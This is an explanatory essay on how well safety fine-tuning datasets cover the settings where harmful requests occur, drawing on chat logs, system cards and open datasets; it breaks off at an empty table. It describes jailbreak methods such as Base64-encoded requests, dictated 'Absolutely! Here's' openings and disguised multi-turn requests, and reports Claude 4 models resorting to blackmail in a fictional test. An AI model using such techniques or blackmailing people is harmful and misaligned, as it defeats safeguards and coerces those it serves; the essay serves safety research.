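# Does safety fine-tuning data cover the contexts where harmful requests arise?

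## Safety fine-tuning data and what it means to cover a context

Safety fine-tuning data are the examples from which a language model learns how to handle harmful requests. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, including much that could help someone commit a crime. The developer then trains it on a much smaller collection of examples of how an assistant should behave, some of which deal with requests for help with fraud, violence, stalking and similar harms. Because no collection can include every such request, developers rely on the model to generalize to requests outside it. How well the model does so may depend on how closely the examples resemble the situations in which people make harmful requests.

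Leading laboratories publish little of their safety fine-tuning data. Outsiders can read the open datasets, but otherwise they have to infer from a model's behaviour what its training may have lacked. This is weaker evidence than the data itself.

### Three forms of data

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning data is a demonstration, which pairs a prompt with a good response for the model to imitate. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an elaborate version. OpenAI placed the relevant part of its safety policy before a prompt, had a model write out its reasoning and answer, and deleted the policy before training on the result, so the trained model had to recall the policy instead of reading it in the prompt.

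A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset of over 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages. The better response is always a refusal. The worse one comes from a copy of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, altered to remove its tendency to refuse. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

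In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only the prompt. The model writes its own response, a grader scores it, and training reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI's grader in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) takes off points for unsafe content in proportion to its severity and adds points for helpfulness. What a model learns depends on the grader as well as the prompts, so a count of prompts cannot show by itself what the model learned. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with invented conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. Another model, trained on the same conversations with an ordinary reward for helpfulness, improved significantly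 on none of them.

### One request, taken apart

Suppose a letting agency gives its staff an AI assistant, and an employee wants to send a tenant a fake letter from the local council to frighten them into moving out. The employee could ask for the letter in many ways, two of which follow.

| Part of the example | Asked outright | Asked in the course of work |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | None | The assistant helps staff with letters to tenants |
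| Earlier turns | None | Several messages about late rent and the layout of official notices |
| Tools | None | Search in the tenants' files; sending of email |
| Request | Forge a council letter to scare a tenant into leaving | Put the last draft under the council's heading and send it to flat 4 |
| Good response | Decline, and explain how lawful notice works | Decline to use the council's name, send nothing, offer a notice in the agency's own name |

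Both columns have the same topic and harmful aim, but the context differs. Context here means everything around the request other than that aim: its wording, its stated purpose, the system prompt, the earlier turns, the language and the available tools. The left column shows a direct request, a single short message with an openly stated aim. The right column shows a disguised request. It lacks cue words such as "forge" and "scare", which sound openly harmful and can prompt a refusal by themselves, and a reader who saw only the last message would find little wrong with it.

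### Topic coverage and context coverage

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety work focuses on whether a subject is harmful, and it is natural to organise a dataset the same way. A dataset covers topics well if it includes every category of harm the developer cares about, and covers contexts well if it includes the settings in which those harms come up. A developer could collect a thousand examples for each of fourteen categories, all phrased like the left column of the table. The list of categories would look complete, but the model would never have seen a request for a forged letter in the middle of a working session.

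RefusEU varies topic and wording separately by crossing 14 categories of crime with 10 styles of asking and 12 languages. But every item is a single question with two answers, so the dataset doesn't cover long conversations or tool use.

López-Ávila and colleagues worked on one topic, political persuasion. They generated requests by subtopic, intention and the persona of the person asking, and they set the length of each request because uncontrolled generation tends to produce short ones. To get refusals for training, they instructed the target model to refuse each request and kept only the answers that a second model accepted as refusals. With one attempt per request, this lost 8,009 requests, or 19.88% of the pool. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut the loss to 79. They note that the lost requests may have been the hardest ones. If so, a dataset can be designed to cover a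 context but end up with much less of it, because requests are lost where the model refuses least readily.

### Shares, rates and the overall failure rate

Three quantities make the idea of coverage more exact. For a context c:

- p(c) is the share of all harmful requests that arise in c. Taken over every context, these shares form the target distribution.
- q(c) is the share of the safety training examples that are set in c.
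- r(c) is the model's harmful compliance rate in c, the share of harmful requests there that it fulfils. Many papers call this the attack success rate.

If the contexts do not overlap and between them take in every harmful request, the overall failure rate is

F = Σ p(c) × r(c), summed over all contexts c.

Using two sets of weights follows earlier work on distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for this problem, describes training and test data as mixtures of the same domains in different proportions. A coverage gap is then a context where q(c) is at or near zero and either p(c) is high or the requests are especially dangerous. The formula treats all failures as equally bad. Anyone more concerned with rare but grave harms can multiply each term by a severity weight.

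Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests of released models show how much r(c) can vary. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with 0.6% of harmful requests in English and 33.65% in Slovenian, although both sets came from the same grid of categories and styles. A developer who tested only in English would have reported a rate of 0.6%.

Comparing such rates across papers takes care because researchers classify answers differently. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a partial answer with disclaimers as compliance, and a lecture or a safe variant as safe. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) has a further class for repetitive or undecidable answers, which stay in the total but count as neither refusal nor harmful compliance. A low r(c) can also mean that the model did not understand the request.

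### Why a gap need not cause a failure

The formula for F does not contain the training share q(c), which affects F only through r(c). Models generalise, sometimes very well, so r(c) depends on all of the training, including examples from other contexts.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with copies of Llama 3.1 that had lost their tendency to refuse. The 8-billion-parameter copy complied with an average of 59.38% of harmful requests across the 12 languages. After training on 2,889 English preference pairs, it complied with 2.52%. Its rate in Slovenian fell from 58.21% to 2.09%, although the training data included no Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages, with 12 times as many pairs, gave a slightly worse average of 3.52%. The 70-billion-parameter copy still complied with 19.80% of the Slovenian requests after English-only training, compared with 1.47% after training on all the languages.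 So when q(c) was zero for Slovenian, the compliance rate was about 2% in one model and about 20% in the other. Both copies had gone through Meta's own safety training before they lost their refusals, and the English pairs may have partly restored what they learned then. A model without that earlier training might generalise less.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on one subject improved the model's behavior on others. When they confined the new conversations to health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. Those evaluations mostly test the model's own conduct, such as deception or cheating on programming tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful requests from users.

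A high q(c) does not guarantee safe behavior either. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts very similar to a test that tempts the model to pursue its goal by unethical means. The assistant resisted the temptation in every transcript, yet the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of transcripts covered the setting well, and most of the reduction came from the quality of the responses.

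*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason generalisation can go wrong. Training examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop, and the model may tie the behaviour to an incidental feature the examples share. The paper traces one such error in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of its training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question came in the same form. Training new models with fewer of those examples, or with true claims added, reduced the error.

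Models may learn to refuse based on surface features in the same way. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request containing the words "invoice" and "voucher", though they could not trace the cause without Anthropic's data. If the harmful examples in a dataset are all direct requests, they all share openly harmful wording. A model that learned to refuse based on that wording would refuse harmless requests that contain it (over-refusal) and fail to refuse harmful requests that lack it, as with the letter to flat 4.

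### Two explanations of failure

The idea that safety training falls short because it is narrower than the model's abilities goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). They took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and tried 30 ways of presenting them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They proposed two causes for the failures they saw.

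They called one cause mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model has skills in areas that safety training never reached. Their clearest example uses Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into an unreadable-looking string of characters. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the 32 prompts when they came as plain text, and with 34% when they came in Base64 with an instruction to answer in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of the encoded prompts. Its answers were mostly unclear because it could not read the encoding, so the vulnerability appeared only in the model capable of reading Base64. A simpler example on their list is replacing "steal" with "pilfer".

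The other cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and is then unlikely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. This can happen even when the request itself is familiar.

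Wei and colleagues backed this up with controls. They tested GPT-4 on 32 requests, and a prompt that dictated the opening of the response succeeded on 22% of them. When they changed the dictated opening to "Hello!", success fell to 6%. The two prompts are about equally odd, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the difference, although the difference is only seven successes against two. A prompt that forbade the usual refusal phrases succeeded on 25%, and reversing its rules reduced success to zero.

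They argued that larger models would cure neither problem, because safety training would have to cover the models' new skills and the conflict between aims is part of the training objective itself. But they conceded that they had only "indirect confirmation", since the companies' data were private. The claim that safety training contained no Base64 was a plausible guess. The Base64 attack also relied on more than a gap in coverage. Encoding the request alone succeeded on only 9% of requests, and much of the attack's success came from demanding an encoded answer. The most effective attack on GPT-4 combined techniques that exploited both problems and succeeded on 94%.

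Later reasoning models complicate the forecast. In an example from OpenAI, its o1 model decodes a request written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, identifies the trick, checks the safety policy and refuses. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the training prompts included encoded requests, so the example could show that the model generalised to a new context or that its training data already covered this one.

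### Telling the explanations apart

The difference matters for repair. More varied examples should help against mismatched generalisation, while competing objectives may call for a different reward.

A matched test, which keeps the harmful aim fixed and changes only the context, can separate failures of generalisation from competition if it changes one thing at a time. If compliance rises when a tester translates a request without adding pressure to comply, that points to a failure of generalisation. If it rises when the tester adds pressure but keeps the familiar wording, competition is the more likely cause. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* uses the second design, testing the same 296 harmful requests with and without added pressure. The judge sees the request without the pressure, so the pressure cannot affect the verdict.

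Retraining gives stronger evidence. If new examples from a context lower r(c) while the reward stays the same, the problem was probably a lack of examples. If a new reward lowers r(c) while the prompts stay the same, as in the control by Jagadeesh and colleagues, covering the prompts was not enough. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case that looks like competition. The researchers trained models for safety and helpfulness in either order and both at once. None of the models learned strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the dataset contained such strategies, so a simple lack of examples cannot explain the result. Retraining results can still mislead, because an instruction to start with "Absolutely!" is itself a context. A developer could add refusals of prompts with that instruction to the data and see the rate fall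 without having resolved the underlying conflict.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds distinct internal signals for the harmfulness of a request and for the decision to refuse. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal drops while the harmfulness signal stays strong. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two signals diverge in certain layers, and replicates this pattern across five model families. In such cases, the model still detects the harm despite the unfamiliar wording. This does not establish that competing objectives caused the failure, because harm detection may have carried over to the new context while refusal did not. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment* supports that reading. Safety on unfamiliar attacks improved considerably when the researchers sampled more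 answers per request, which suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but applied it unreliably. A missing harmfulness signal would be clearer evidence, because a conflict between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the failure if the model never detected the harm.

After Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The behavioural training might have rewarded such conduct, the conduct might have generalised from other training, or a gap in safety training might have let the model revert to patterns from pretraining. Under either of the first two explanations, further reinforcement learning should have made the behaviour worse, but it made it better. The researchers now hold the gap largely responsible, because the safety data at the time consisted almost entirely of chat. Their argument is reasonable but not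 conclusive, since a reward can improve behaviour overall and still worsen it in a few contexts.

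## Finding out where harmful requests arise

To find a coverage gap, a developer must estimate the target distribution, p(c), which nobody can observe directly. The evidence comes from public chat logs, traffic on providers' own products, providers' misuse reports, and databases of harmful incidents. Each source covers a different selection of what people do with language models, and most published figures count something other than harmful requests.

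### Public chat logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users needed no account and got free access in exchange for consenting to publication. The researchers ran two automatic classifiers over the users' messages. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05% as toxic, and Detoxify, an open tool, flagged 8.12%. At least one tool flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of what the Moderation tool flagged.

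These figures are old and describe the visitors to one free service. Anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not make from their own accounts, while the consent notice may have deterred people planning crimes. Toxicity also differs from harmful intent, since a lurid story can be toxic without hurting anyone and a forged letter from the council can be polite.

The rate of flagged messages and the mix of languages both vary with the site where conversations are collected. Zhao and colleagues ran the Moderation tool on 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection similar to WildChat, and it flagged 3.08% of user messages, about half the rate in WildChat. English makes up 78% of the messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat, so a developer who assumed that harmful requests follow the general mix of languages would estimate their non-English share at 22% from the first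 log or 47% from the second.

Counting messages can also give a different picture from counting people. Zhao and colleagues searched for well-known jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet. The most frequent appeared 3,903 times but came from 211 users, while another appeared 2,337 times and came from 531 users.

The age of the logs matters less than one might expect, at least for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last answer, and compared the rate of bad answers with the rate in ChatGPT traffic. For three GPT-5 models, the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, where the model carries out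 tasks with tools, than for the rest. Those six categories measure the model's own conduct, such as misreporting what it has finished, rather than harmful requests. Still, about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few involved agentic work, so a log like this provides very little evidence about harmful requests made in the middle of a long task.

### What a moderation classifier finds

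Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they usually search a log with a moderation classifier and study what it flags. This makes the evidence partly circular. A classifier is trained on examples already labelled as harmful, and it is best at detecting similar requests, which tend to be openly worded. Safety fine-tuning data often contain the same sort of example. A developer who compares the flagged requests with the fine-tuning data will therefore find that they look alike and may conclude that coverage is good, even though the classifier has missed the same kinds of requests that the fine-tuning data lack. In the letting agency's log, it might catch the direct request for a forged letter and miss the disguised one.

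The overlap between the two WildChat classifiers gives a rough estimate of how many toxic messages they both missed. One classifier flagged 8.12% of messages, the other flagged 6.05%, and 3.73% were flagged by both. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, by counting how many animals they catch in both of two rounds. If the classifiers flagged toxic messages independently and raised no false alarms, the true share of toxic messages would be 8.12% × 6.05% ÷ 3.73%, or about 13.2%. Toxic messages that neither classifier flagged would then make up about 2.7% of all messages.

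Neither condition holds exactly. False alarms push the estimate up, although Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. The same messages are probably also easy for both classifiers to detect, which pushes the estimate down. Both could miss a polite request for help with fraud, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test of this weakness, using an automatic monitor that looks for misconduct by OpenAI's own coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4. The researchers reran the monitor on known cases after removing most or all of the description of each case's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts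 rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of these cases had the category been new. A developer could test a classifier of users' requests the same way, by hiding one kind of request from it and measuring how many known cases of that kind it still catches.

The most obvious remedy is to have people read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier did not flag. The sample has to be fairly large. About 2.36 million user messages in WildChat carried no flag from either classifier. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and found no harmful requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or about 3,500 undetected harmful requests. If they found ten, the best estimate would be nearly 12,000. Reviewers would need to see each message in its conversation and record the context of every harmful request, because the aim is to estimate p(c) as well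 as the total.

Unlike outsiders, providers can also read a banned account's earlier conversations, including those that no classifier flagged. This finds disguised requests from people already known to have harmful aims, though it can't show how common such people are.

### Hard prompts and representative prompts

OpenAI uses its production traffic, the conversations people have with its released models, for two different measurements. One is a test built from hard cases. Its earlier Standard evaluations had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the test to show further progress. Other fixed tests have a similar problem. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports average safety scores of at least 99% in one collection of fixed tests and 97.5% in another. On new prompts written for the paper, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models scored 93.8%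 and the largest 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 on the fixed tests.

OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks to get around this problem. Their conversations represent challenging examples from production and are built around cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 stayed within policy in 99.3% of the conversations about non-violent wrongdoing, 82.2% of those about harassment and 86.8% of those about hate. OpenAI attributed the hate result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The benchmarks still have the problem of detection, because somebody has to notice a poor response before it can become a test case.

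The other measurement estimates how often the model breaks policy in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, removed the last answer, had GPT-5.5 write a new one and labelled the result automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate the harassment policy before any other safeguards applied. The failure rate on the hard harassment conversations was 17.8%, more than 300 times as high. Both figures can be right, because most traffic has nothing to do with harassment and the hard conversations were chosen because models do badly in them.

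Neither figure is an estimate of the target distribution. The representative estimate counts bad answers, and the number of bad answers depends on how many people ask as well as on how often the model complies. Let h be the share of all turns that contain a request for harassment, and F the share of those requests that the model fulfils. If bad answers follow only from such requests, the measured rate is

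v = h × F.

A rate of 0.056% could mean that 0.56% of turns contain such a request and the model fulfils one in ten of them, or that 5.6% do and it fulfils one in a hundred. To estimate p(c), OpenAI would have to label the requests in the same random sample, including those the model refused, and sort them by context.

The estimates are also sensitive to method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which introduced them as a pilot, put the rate of harassment violations at about 0.047%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts it at 8.6 in 100,000 turns, or 0.0086%, for the largest GPT-5.6 model. That is less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 figure, but OpenAI changed its method between the two estimates and warns that they are not comparable. When it ran both models through the new method, it found no significant difference for harassment, so most of the drop must come from the measurement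 or from changes in the traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked such forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, resampling predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Scores on the hard prompts predicted it in 7 of 13, about as well as chance. But for GPT-5.4, resampling did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had barely moved. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

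For a study of contexts, the exclusions matter more than these errors. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and all use through the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. The letting agency's assistant would probably run through the API, so its conversations would not be in the sample. A person planning a fraud also has some reason to choose a Temporary Chat. The researchers separately studied about 120,000 Codex sessions, but these came from OpenAI's own employees, who are unlikely to be typical of people with harmful aims.

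OpenAI has extended its hard tests to more contexts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on tests with conversations in which the model can act through connected services. Other tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals a harmful intention. The tests can show how well a model handles these settings but not how often they occur, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty.

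### How many conversations a random sample needs

If a kind of failure occurs at rate v per turn, a random sample needs k ÷ v turns on average to contain k cases. A hundred cases is a reasonable target because it is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the sample needs about 3 ÷ v turns.

| Rate of the failure | Turns for a 95% chance of one case | Turns for about 100 cases |
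|---|---|---|
| 0.056% (harassment, GPT-5.5) | 5,400 | 180,000 |
| 0.0086% (harassment, GPT-5.6) | 35,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

Finding out which contexts failures come from takes many more turns. If 5% of the harassment failures at the GPT-5.5 rate came from conversations with tools, collecting a hundred of those would take about 3.6 million turns. Mapping where harmful requests arise takes fewer turns, because refused requests also count and there are probably many more of them than failures.

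Automatic labelling makes it practical to review large numbers of turns, but it also introduces errors. In 180,000 turns with 100 real failures, a grader that wrongly flags one turn in a thousand would add about 180 false cases, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. People therefore have to check the flagged cases even when the grader looks very accurate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its method is limited to behaviour that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages. To study rarer behaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which the researcher deliberately draws more conversations from the places where failures are likely, then gives each of them less weight in the total. If long sessions with tools make up 1% of traffic and 20% of the sample, each case found there counts as one twentieth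 of a case. The same design suits a search for disguised requests, provided that the researcher still draws some conversations from everywhere else, so that the sample is not again limited to what somebody expected to find.

### Misuse reports and incident databases

Some harms are too rare to find with a random sample of practical size, and the best evidence for them is often a single documented case. Providers publish reports on people and groups they have caught misusing their models. A report can follow one operation through many conversations and show how the user divided the work, which no single message would reveal. But it covers only what the provider detected and chose to publish, and it seldom states how much traffic the provider searched, so readers can't work out p(c) from it.

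The circularity affects these reports too, though perhaps less severely. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment, and these could catch an operation made up of harmless-looking requests. One report of such an operation shows that the context exists, and a developer can then check whether the training data contain anything like it.

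Incident databases collect cases by harm rather than by request, so they don't depend on a moderation classifier. A case is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and makes it public. Harassment of a well-known person is more likely to meet these conditions than a forged letter to a tenant. A record may also describe the damage in detail without any information about what the user typed.

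Deniz and colleagues tried to turn such records into tests. They had a language model retrieve cases from AIAAIC, a database of incidents and controversies involving AI, and write new harmful prompts based on them. They then selected prompts largely for how well they distinguished between models. The prompts' subjects come from real events, but a language model wrote the wording and the selection process determined the mix of prompts. They are useful for testing whether a model recognises a documented kind of harm in new words, but they are poor evidence of how the people involved asked for help.

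### When the text does not reveal the purpose

All of these methods assume that a reviewer can recognise a harmful request by reading it, which is often impossible. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, point out that when two people send identical text, it can't show that their intentions differ. They asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven requests that could come from an ordinary user or a malicious one. They told them that refusing might turn away honest users and that answering might help dishonest ones.

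| Request | Answer | Unsure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| Common scams, to find out whether the user's parents fell for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| How a burglar in the news carried out the crime | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How scammers obtain personal data, to prevent a leak | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
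| Which pornographic sites exist, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |

Most respondents favored answering only two of the seven requests and refusing only two others. An innocent purpose did not guarantee majority support for answering. Most respondents would have refused the parent who wanted to block pornographic sites, even though the parent had as good a reason as the person worried about scams. The survey was small, used one wording per request, and asked only whether the model should answer, not what a good answer should contain.

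Whether a logged request is harmful sometimes depends on who sent it and why, not on its text. If 1,000 people ask for a list of common scams in the same words, and ten of them intend to commit one, the log will contain 1,000 identical lines. A reviewer who gives them all the same label will be wrong about ten if the label is "harmless" and about 990 if it is "harmful".

Labelling ambiguous requests separately at least makes the uncertainty visible. Suppose a review finds 40 clearly harmful requests, 30 of them direct, and 60 ambiguous requests, none of them direct. Direct requests make up 75% of the harmful total if all the ambiguous ones are innocent, but 30% if all of them are malicious. So the choice of how to label ambiguous requests can change the estimated target distribution more than most sampling errors would. Earlier messages or account history might narrow the range, though Xu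 and colleagues note that the benefit of such information remains untested.

Another approach is to label the answer without judging the sender's intention. OpenAI did this in the safe-completion training of its GPT-5 models. A list of a scam's warning signs is safe to give to all 1,000 people, but a ready-made scam script is not. Better coverage can't teach a model to tell ten fraudsters from 990 honest people who use the same words, but more training examples can teach it what to put in the answer they all receive.

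## What published safety datasets contain

A developer who has estimated where harmful requests arise can compare that estimate with q(c), the share of safety training examples set in each context. If a dataset is open, anyone can download it and count the examples in each context. The papers that introduce these datasets also give part of the answer, since they usually report who wrote the prompts, in what format and in which languages.

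### Mostly tests, mostly in English

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 112 (77.8%) are intended only for evaluation, while 6 (4.2%) consist of good conversations between users and models, written for training.

The review behind these figures stops at 17 December 2024, so it misses two years of work. It also leaves out images, audio, non-public data, and datasets for multimodal or code-generating models. Leaving out code probably removes some of the material closest to tool use. The review defines safety broadly, and 33 of its 144 datasets measure social bias while another 23 concern moral and social values, so the percentages describe much more than data on harmful requests.

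Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, 10 are only in Chinese, and 16 combine English with other languages. One of these 16 covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets cover 31 languages in total.

Very few of the datasets record natural conversations. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Language models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. Either way, the wording reflects somebody's idea of what a harmful request looks like, which may differ from what a person with a harmful aim would type.

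Reuse is growing too. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 (57.6%) took some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. This makes the supply of examples look more varied than it is, and a context missing from the old dataset stays missing unless somebody adds it. The supply also seems to have become concentrated. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) combined 69,454 harmful requests from 13 public sources into one pool, and 48,429 of them (70%) came from a single dataset, WildJailbreak. GPT-4 wrote that dataset's direct requests.

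Some researchers also train on datasets that others built as tests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes all its multilingual training prompts from XSafety, a test set of 2,800 queries in ten languages. *TRACE* (2026) trains on 400 requests from two tests, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Each request is a single message, although the paper also evaluates its models on longer conversations. Training on a test provides more examples, but researchers can then no longer use that test to check the model's coverage.

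### What crowdworkers wrote for Anthropic

HH-RLHF (the HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), which Anthropic published in 2022, is one of the most widely used open datasets for safety training. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 200 models trained on it. Researchers still use it. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains on HH-RLHF and on 10,000 examples from a later dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

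Crowdworkers produced Anthropic's data by chatting with a model. For about 73% of it, they asked for help or advice. For the rest, known as the harmless part, they tried to get harmful answers. They marked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the preferred response. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm, hoping for more varied conversations.

Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the workers' attempts with a clustering algorithm and named the ten resulting groups racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, violence, drugs, sexual content, privacy, harmful pranks, and irrelevant. The attempts ranged widely in seriousness, from questions about violent crimes to one about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The groups cover a fair range of topics but contain no information about context.

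The researchers then read a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part. They rated only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. If the sample is representative, the 42,000 conversations include about 5,000 good examples of how to handle a harmful request. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and their standard for an acceptable reply is poorly suited to conversations where the prompt was harmless.

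The effect of harmful preferred responses depends on the training method. In preference training, a mildly harmful response can be the right choice next to a worse one. But many developers first train the model to imitate the preferred responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments, and more than two fifths of those in the harmless part are harmful. A dataset can therefore include prompts from a context without showing a good way to respond to them.

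### How much disguise the prompts contain

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) compares the amount of disguise in training prompts with the amount in prompts people sent to chatbots. The researchers had GPT-4 list the tactics in each prompt that might get a harmful request past a model's safety training.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts examined | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (training set) | 500 | 1.77 |
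| Safety-Tuned Llamas (training set) | 500 | 1.82 |
| Safe RLHF (training set) | 500 | 2.07 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (chat log) | 7,873 | 5.49 |
| WildChat (chat log) | 8,981 | 6.93 |

The contrast is large partly because of how the log prompts were selected. The researchers started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's Moderation tool had flagged. They ran the prompts through a model with light safety training and kept only those that drew a harmful answer, which removed plain requests that the model refused. They kept 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations. The training prompts were not filtered this way, so the table compares ordinary training prompts with some of the most difficult prompts in the logs.

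The counting method may have widened the contrast further. GPT-4 used a list of 35 known tactics, which the researchers had found by reading about 200 of the log prompts, so it may have been better at spotting the kinds of disguise common in the logs. The three training sets are also not fully independent. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that most of its prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming data and from BeaverTails, another public dataset.

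The table is therefore poor evidence about typical harmful requests, but better evidence about those that models comply with. The log prompts come only from contexts where a lightly trained model often complied with harmful requests, and the three training sets contain little like them. The count covers only disguise within one message, so it leaves out aims that a user spreads over several turns.

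Wu and Wei provide another sign that public examples tend to be openly worded. They tested whether a simple classifier that uses only the words in a text could separate the labels in public safety datasets, such as harmful and harmless. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the positive label above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 datasets where they could score it. However, many of these datasets train moderation classifiers rather than assistants, and the classifier may have separated the labels by topic rather than by cue words. To get harder examples, Wu and Wei had Claude rewrite public requests as a real person might type them. A question about making counterfeit money became one about which home printers produce passable twenty-pound notes.

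### The composition of later training sets

Later open datasets are larger, and some include disguised harmful requests. To prevent over-refusal, developers also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, labeled "harmless look-alikes" in the table below.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Turns | Languages | System prompts or tools | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
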